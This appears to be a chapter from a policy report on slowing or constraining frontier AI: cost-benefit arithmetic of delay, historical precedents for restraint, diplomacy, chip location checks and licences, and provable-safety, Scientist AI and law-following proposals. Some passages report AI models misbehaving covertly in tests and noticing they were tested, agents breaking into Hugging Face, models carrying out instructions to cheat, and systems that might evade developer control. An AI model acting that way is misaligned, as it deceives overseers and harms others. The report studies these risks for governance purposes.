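Slower AI development could mean later cures and slower economic growth. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent B deaths a year and that a law delays it by d years. If the delay lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills N people by Δp, it saves more lives than it costs when

Δp × N > d × B

Suppose AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, about a sixth of the world's total, and a law delays it by one year. If an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the delay has to lower its probability by more than 0.125 percentage points for the expected lives saved to exceed the lives lost. If the catastrophe would kill 100 million people, the reduction has to exceed 10 percentage points. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction in the risk of extinction.

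The case for delay is weaker if one counts only economic output. Suppose AI would permanently raise annual growth by 3 percentage points. A year's delay would make output about 3 per cent lower in every later year, while extinction would make it 100 per cent lower. So the delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 3 percentage points to be worthwhile. This calculation values people only for what they produce.

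Neither result changes much if AI would save 5 million lives a year instead of 10 million. The results depend most on how much the delay reduces the risk of extinction, which nobody has measured. If that risk is 10 per cent, a year's delay need only remove an eightieth of it to save more lives than are lost by waiting. Amodei thinks a delay of a year or two could reduce the risk greatly. But if Belrose is right that a pause would increase the risk, Δp is negative, and the delay loses lives both by postponing AI's benefits and by making extinction more likely.

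A well-designed slowdown would also sacrifice fewer benefits than this suggests. Hospitals and laboratories could keep using existing models, and many useful applications have not yet spread widely. Fist and colleagues want any policy to minimise delays to the spread of existing AI, and ideally to speed it up. The only benefits lost would then be those that existing models cannot provide.

### Earlier attempts at restraint

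In July 1974 a group of prominent biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they might create dangerous bacteria or viruses. Scientists apparently kept to the moratorium, which lasted only months but gave them time to write safety rules. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of the moratorium with graded safety precautions, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976. Two years later, genetic engineers made human insulin in bacteria.

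The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 worked much less well. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme grew until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and a Russian president first admitted that the military was responsible in 1992.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has been the most successful case. Countries agreed to reduce chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, later tightened the limits, and have phased out nearly 99 per cent of those chemicals. Manufacturers developed substitutes, richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the chemicals in the air. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned chemical,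 later traced much of it to eastern China, and then saw emissions fall again.

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for some experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It exempted some projects and ended the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a special review for such research. The pause covered only federal funding, so it did not bind private or foreign laboratories. President Trump ordered another funding pause in May 2025.

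Many countries forbid starting a pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo, although no worldwide treaty does. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Nobody has publicly confirmed a similar birth by another team, but American start-ups began raising money for research on embryo editing in 2025.

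| Case | Who had to hold back | Could others see a violation? | Substitute | Temptation to continue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small group of laboratories | Usually, once scientists published | Safer experiments | Moderate | Held for months, then became rules |
| Biological weapons | Many states, few with large programmes | Rarely | Other weapons | Strong for the Soviet military | Large secret breach |
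| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Few manufacturers | Yes, in the atmosphere | Good ones | Weak once substitutes existed | Held, with limited cheating |
| Dangerous virus research | Laboratories with US federal funding | Yes, through grants | Safer research | Moderate | Held for three years within its scope |
| Heritable genome editing | Any capable clinic | Often only after a birth | Embryo screening | Weak for most parents | One known breach |
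| Frontier AI | A few companies, for now | Large training runs often, internal use rarely | Existing and specialised models, in part | Very strong | Undecided |

Restraint held best in these five cases when few people had to comply, others could see what they were doing, and they had an alternative, though five cases cannot prove a general rule. It is encouraging that AI development currently has few leading companies and needs conspicuous data centres. But a company that stops can give up hundreds of billions of dollars, and a government may believe it is giving up military superiority, while no one in the DNA moratorium had comparable incentives to continue.

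The Montreal Protocol offers the most useful lessons for AI. Its trade restrictions made staying out costly, as controls on advanced chips could, and its payments made joining easier. Governments might similarly offer countries that accept limits a share of the benefits of existing models. But AI has no equivalent of the substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, because a less capable model does not give an army or a company the advantage it wants from a more capable one.

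### Diplomacy so far

After President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). China's statement used a different name for the dialogue, the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two countries planned another exchange by November. If an AI agent escaped and attacked a foreign power station, such a channel could help a government prove that it had not ordered the attack. The channel resembles the early steps in Scher and colleagues' proposed path to a treaty, but it does not commit either country to slow down.

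America's chip controls complicate these talks. They give the United States more time to slow down safely, but they also give China reason to suspect that any limit on AI is another way to keep it behind.

Britain wants a wider agreement. In September the prime minister, Andy Burnham, presented his country as an honest broker that could use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to negotiate one, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), named the proposed agreement the "Manchester Compact". The full statement from 10 Downing Street lists four guardrails:

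- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these limits the pace of development or caps capability, so the compact would be closer to regulation than to a fundamental constraint. Countries might make it stricter if they decided that people could not keep control of self-improving AI without limiting it. Burnham wrote to a parliamentary committee that the AI Security Institute had warned him that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though the institute was highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he also wrote that the institute had found no reliable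 evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

Politico, as relayed by the Greek news site Enikos, reports that the British plan needs the consent of both the United States and China, and that few people know what form the compact will take. One senior figure familiar with the talks suggested starting with something like a coalition of the willing. Such a coalition could produce shared standards for testing and reporting, but it could not enforce a slowdown without the two leading AI powers.

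Britain takes over the presidency at the Miami meeting in December 2026, and the AI Security Institute has promised to publish details of proposed international standards before then. Politico expects Burnham to avoid any major step there and to begin private negotiations instead. The leaders' summit is due in Manchester in November 2027, and Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait that long to act.

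## Constraints built into chips and into AI systems

A speed limit works only if drivers obey it or the police catch those who don't. A lorry can also be fitted with a governor, which stops the engine from pushing it past a set speed. Some researchers want similar limits built into chips and AI systems, so that the chips would stop working during a forbidden training run, or an AI system would be unable to do a certain kind of harm. But someone has to install such limits, and lorries in Europe have governors because the law requires them.

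### Why chips are the obvious place to start

Frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips. TSMC makes most advanced chips, and Nvidia, an American company, designs most of those used for AI. A rule that bound Nvidia and a few competitors would therefore cover most new AI computers worldwide.

Controlling the supply of chips has not been enough to control where they end up. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, mentions an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025 (with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million), or about a third of the country's AI computing power. Export controls rely heavily on what sellers and buyers declare, and a check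 built into the chip could provide independent evidence.

### Locating a chip

Many modern AI chips can prove their identity with a cryptographic key. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how officials could use this to check where a chip is. A trusted server at a known location sends a signal, the chip returns a reply that only it could have signed, and the server times the exchange. Since nothing travels faster than light, a chip that replies after t seconds can be no further away than

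300,000 km per second × t ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It could be in Malaysia, but not in mainland China. A slow reply is much weaker evidence that the chip is far away, because a busy network could also have caused the delay, so it would be better grounds for an inspection than for a fine.

Location checks can expose smuggling. They do nothing to limit what a chip's lawful owner does with it.

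### Licences that run out

A usage licence would restrict the owner too. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence key that unlocks a chip for a set amount of work. After that, the chip shuts down or runs slowly until its owner gets another licence. A stolen chip would soon lose most of its value.

Suppose each licence allows a chip to perform 10^21 operations, about a month's work on the assumptions used earlier. A company with 10,000 chips could then perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, before it needed new licences. Each renewal would give the authority a chance to refuse. But if the chips only count operations, the authority would have to find out by other means whether the operations were used to train a frontier model or to answer customers' questions.

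*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes moving this check onto the chip as well. The manufacturer would seal the AI chip and a second processor together in a tamper-proof enclosure. This "guarantee processor" could confirm how the owner was using the chip without revealing the model or its data, and could enforce rules, such as a limit on the computation used to train any one model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the enclosure should be able to disable the chip permanently if someone tampers with it.

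The main attraction of the design is that governments could decide on the rules after the chips were made. The difficulty is in the engineering. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* singles out the tasks of building a secure processor that others can verify and a tamper-proof enclosure.

### Keys held by rival governments

China would be unlikely to accept a lock on its AI infrastructure that only the US government could open. Finke describes a treaty whose members jointly hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any member can halt development by withholding its key. For instance, large clusters might need a new licence each month, signed by every member.

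Under an ordinary treaty, a country that loses faith in the agreement can go back to training models. With shared keys, a breakdown leaves the clusters switched off. This makes cheating less attractive, but it also gives every member a way to blackmail the others. Suppose there are five members, and each has a 10 per cent chance in a given year of refusing to sign for some unrelated reason, such as a trade dispute. If all five must sign, the chance of a shutdown is

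1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41 per cent

If any four signatures are enough, it falls to about 8 per cent, but then no country could stop a project that it alone considered dangerous.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines a gentler version, in which the chips enforce an agreed set of rules and members must sign any change to them. If the members fall out, the old rules stay in force and permitted work continues. A country that can make its own chips could still leave by producing some without the mechanism, but this would happen slowly enough for others to respond. The paper also argues that a lasting say over the rules could reassure a country that is militarily strong but falling behind in AI, which might otherwise be tempted to use force while it still could. Authorities would still need to track chips to some degree.

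### What exists in late 2026

| Mechanism | What it is for | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location software on customers' servers | Helps owners show where their chips are | In use on over 100,000 Nvidia chips |
| Timed location checks | Rule out distant countries | Demonstrated on H100 chips |
| Usage licences | Stop a chip after a set amount of work | Designed in outline |
| Guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure | Enforces rules on how the owner uses the chip | Designed in outline |
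| Shared keys | Let treaty members stop each other's clusters | Proposed |

In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that secure cryptography on chips would take one to three years and tamper-evident chips one to five. Many chips already have the cryptography, but nobody knows how well it would resist a determined attacker. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would therefore start with inspectors who have physical access to the chips, and rely on inspectors less as on-chip mechanisms improve.

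On 30 November Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (firms that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to install its location software, Fleet Intelligence. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains that the software is a light program on the customer's servers and has no remote off switch. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will also inspect chips after delivery, but has not said what happens to customers who fail to comply.

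### The Chip Security Act

American legislators want to make location checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed a House committee 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). That month the chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them (Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026)).

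Support for the act grew in November, when reports drew attention to a criminal investigation into alleged smuggling by Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of Nvidia. Megaspeed says it obeys export law. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill already contained the act, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it. On 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to keep the act in the final version. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

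The act would mostly help the government find chips. The June version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism for exported AI chips that can reveal illegal diversion. Regular audits or a trustworthy company's declarations could count as such a mechanism. The text does not direct the department to require kill switches or physical changes to the chip for checking its location, and it exempts chips inside the United States. The department could also waive the rules if they unduly burdened American competitiveness. If the final law resembles this version, it will not limit training in American data centres.

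Foster wants to go further and stop chips without an export licence from starting up, a plan Reuters reported in 2025. He now intends to introduce a bill next year that would require every advanced chip to verify its licence before connecting. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that Nvidia has opposed such switches because they would give hackers a way into its chips. The objection is serious, since a fault in a licensing system could shut down a hospital's computers as well as a forbidden training run. A licence stored on the chip itself would lower the risk because it would not need a constant remote connection, but whoever issued renewals would have great power over the chips' owners.

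A lock would also apply only to new chips. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip had a lock, chips without one would still provide an eighth of the total after three years. Those chips would be as powerful as they are today, so authorities would have to find and monitor them by other means. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare hardware controls, tracing and legal force to the legs of a tripod, which falls over if any leg is missing.

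### Proving that an AI system is safe

Limits on chips restrict how much people can compute. A different line of research tries to constrain what the resulting AI system can do.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a programme with three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which anyone can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate. Weaker versions would prove only that the probability of a violation is below some figure.

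Suppose an AI system sets the dose on a hospital drug pump every hour. The world model says that half of the drug in a patient's blood is gone an hour later, so if c is the current level and u is the new dose, the next level is

0.5 × c + u

The specification is that the level must never exceed 10. A small program between the AI and the pump reduces any dose above 5 to exactly 5. If the level is at most 10 now, then in an hour it will be at most

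0.5 × 10 + 5 = 10

and the same reasoning applies to every hour after that. The proof holds whatever dose the AI requests, so nobody has to understand how the AI works.

Nobody knows how to write the requirement "the patient comes to no harm" as a formula. Harm depends on the patient's other illnesses, what the nurse does after reading the screen, and which side effects the patient would accept. Any list of forbidden outcomes would leave out some injuries and rule out some treatments that people want.

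### Can anyone specify the physical world?

Critics think even the first proof guarantees less than it seems to. If a patient's failing kidneys leave 70 per cent of the drug in the blood after an hour, a dose of 5 every hour eventually raises the level to nearly 17. The proof is still valid, but it relies on a model that doesn't fit this patient. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can model or measure bodies and societies precisely enough for a proof to apply to them.

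Supporters reply that a world model can include what people don't know. If engineers allow for any patient who retains up to 80 per cent of the drug, they can cap the dose at 2, since

0.8 × 10 + 2 = 10

But a typical patient's level would then settle at 4 or below, which may be too little to help. Ignorance therefore makes a system less useful, and the loss would be much greater for an AI system that negotiates contracts or runs a laboratory than for a pump.

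*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) suggests a way to reduce this cost. An agent would learn a model of its environment while building a simplified, symbolic version for a verifier to analyse. Researchers can already measure the error in some learned models, so engineers would know how large a safety margin to leave. The agent could also detect when events differed from the model's predictions. The paper presents this as a vision for future agents, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists systems guaranteed to meet their specifications as a subject for research.

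### Is proof the only path?

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro make a stronger claim in *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (2023). They argue that a superintelligent system might outwit any human guard but could never do something mathematically impossible. As Finke summarises their plan, researchers would extract the algorithms that a neural network has learned and attach a proof that each one meets the safety requirements. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking it is mechanical, so people could use a proof written by an AI they did not trust. Tegmark and Omohundro also want chips that run only programs that come with such a proof.

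Much of what a network has learned may be impossible to extract. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who can program the rocket-steering method she has discovered, but cannot write down how she recognises her mother. An AI system restricted to verified code would lack abilities that cannot be written down. Verification is also slow. Engineers needed about 20 person-years to prove the correctness of some 8,700 lines of code at the core of the seL4 operating system.

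*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) adds a theoretical limit, an impossibility theorem about approving AI agents. A gatekeeper can work within this limit by rejecting every program that nobody has proved safe, as long as people are willing to lose some harmless ones.

Proof seems most promising for small, critical components, such as the lock on a chip or the software that limits how much money an agent can spend. Controlling a superintelligence by proof would require a specification covering everything it might do, and no one has one. If Tegmark and Omohundro are right that proof is the only way to control such a system, and it turns out not to be possible, their argument supports a halt.

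Provable safety would also still need a regulator, though the regulator's work would change. A developer can reach the market sooner by skipping the proof, so a law would have to require it, at least for systems that control things like power grids. Officials could test the AI's behaviour less extensively, but they would have to approve the world model and the specification, because a mistake in either would make the proof worthless.

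### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio thinks the danger comes mainly from agents, because they pursue goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. One part would generate theories to explain the evidence. Another would answer questions by weighting those theories by probability, so its answers would reflect uncertainty when the evidence allowed several explanations.

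Scientist AI could help researchers directly, or it could act as a guardrail that blocks an agent's actions when they are too likely to cause harm. Suppose one theory has a probability of 95 per cent and implies a 0.1 per cent chance that a proposed action causes harm, while another has a probability of 5 per cent and implies a 20 per cent chance. The overall risk is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 1.1 per cent

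A more cautious guardrail would use the worst estimate from any plausible theory, here 20 per cent. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) proved that, under certain assumptions, such cautious estimates put a reliable upper limit on the true risk. They tried the method in a simulation far simpler than a frontier model.

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit with about $30 million in funding, to build such a system. He told Fortune in January 2026 that the research had made him much more optimistic about finding a technical solution. That is encouraging from a scientist who has long warned about AI, but it is his opinion of his own project, not a test result.

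The main objection is that a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. If someone asks it which action would best achieve a goal and then carries out the answer, the predictor and the person together behave much like an agent. Customers also want software that does the work for them, so a company that sold only predictions would probably lose business to one that sold agents. Using Scientist AI as a guardrail partly solves this commercial problem, because companies could keep their agents. But the guardrail would slow the agents down and sometimes block harmless actions, and a company could decline to install it. A law could require an independent guardrail on any agent with access to critical systems, but legislators would then have to decide how much risk to allow.

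### AI that obeys the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want developers to design AI agents that refuse to break important laws, including criminal law, even when instructed to. A human employee has reason to refuse an illegal order because obeying could lead to prison, but an AI agent loyal only to its user has no such reason. They worry that such agents would be "AI henchmen", committing any crime on request. At present, an AI agent that breaks into a computer commits no crime, because the law doesn't recognise it as capable of committing one. Under their proposal, the law would impose duties on AI agents without necessarily giving them rights.

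The proposal does not need a new definition of safety, because statutes and court decisions already describe many forbidden harms in detail. Developers also have a method for teaching written rules, which OpenAI calls deliberative alignment, in which a model learns the text of a policy and practises reasoning about it before acting. OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research reported in September 2025 that this training cut covert misbehaviour by the o3 model from 13 per cent of test cases to 0.4 per cent. The rules in that experiment covered deception, not the law, and the improvement may be smaller than it looks because the models sometimes realised they were being tested.

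Other evidence is less encouraging. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that language models were much more willing than people to carry out instructions to cheat, and that specific prohibitions curbed this better than general appeals to ethics. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did something that would be a crime if a person did it deliberately. Developers have not committed to making their systems follow the law strictly, either. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 treats the rule of law as one value to weigh among others, and reserves absolute prohibitions for a few extreme harms.

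Training a model to obey the law makes obedience more likely but does not guarantee it. The worst case is a system that evades its developer's control, and such a system might ignore its legal training as well. Obedience could also do harm, because a dictator's laws may require terrible things and an AI that obeyed them would make him stronger. Restricting the duty to basic laws, such as those against violence, theft and hacking, would reduce this danger but not remove it.

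Law-following AI cannot replace regulation, because the law supplies the rules it follows and another law is needed to make developers adopt it. O'Keefe and colleagues consider it most urgent for agents that work for governments, where an agent that follows illegal orders could do the most damage. A legislature could start by forbidding officials to buy or use such agents.

### What would keep the constraints in place

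Each of these constraints slows the developer, loses it customers or makes its products less capable, so a competitor that leaves them out gains an advantage. For hardware, a law can address this by requiring the constraints when chips are made. The government could then regulate one large chip designer and a few smaller ones instead of supervising every company that buys the chips, although a foreign manufacturer might still sell chips without locks.

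Constraints in the design of an AI system are harder to require, because any company with enough computing power can build a different system. Someone would also have to confirm that the system a company runs is the one it verified. Chips could help with this if the developer registered a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved model and a guarantee processor compared it with the model being run. This check would not be available for open-weight models run on ordinary chips.

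The law would also have to cover internal deployment, because otherwise a developer could use an unconstrained version of its current model to build the next one.
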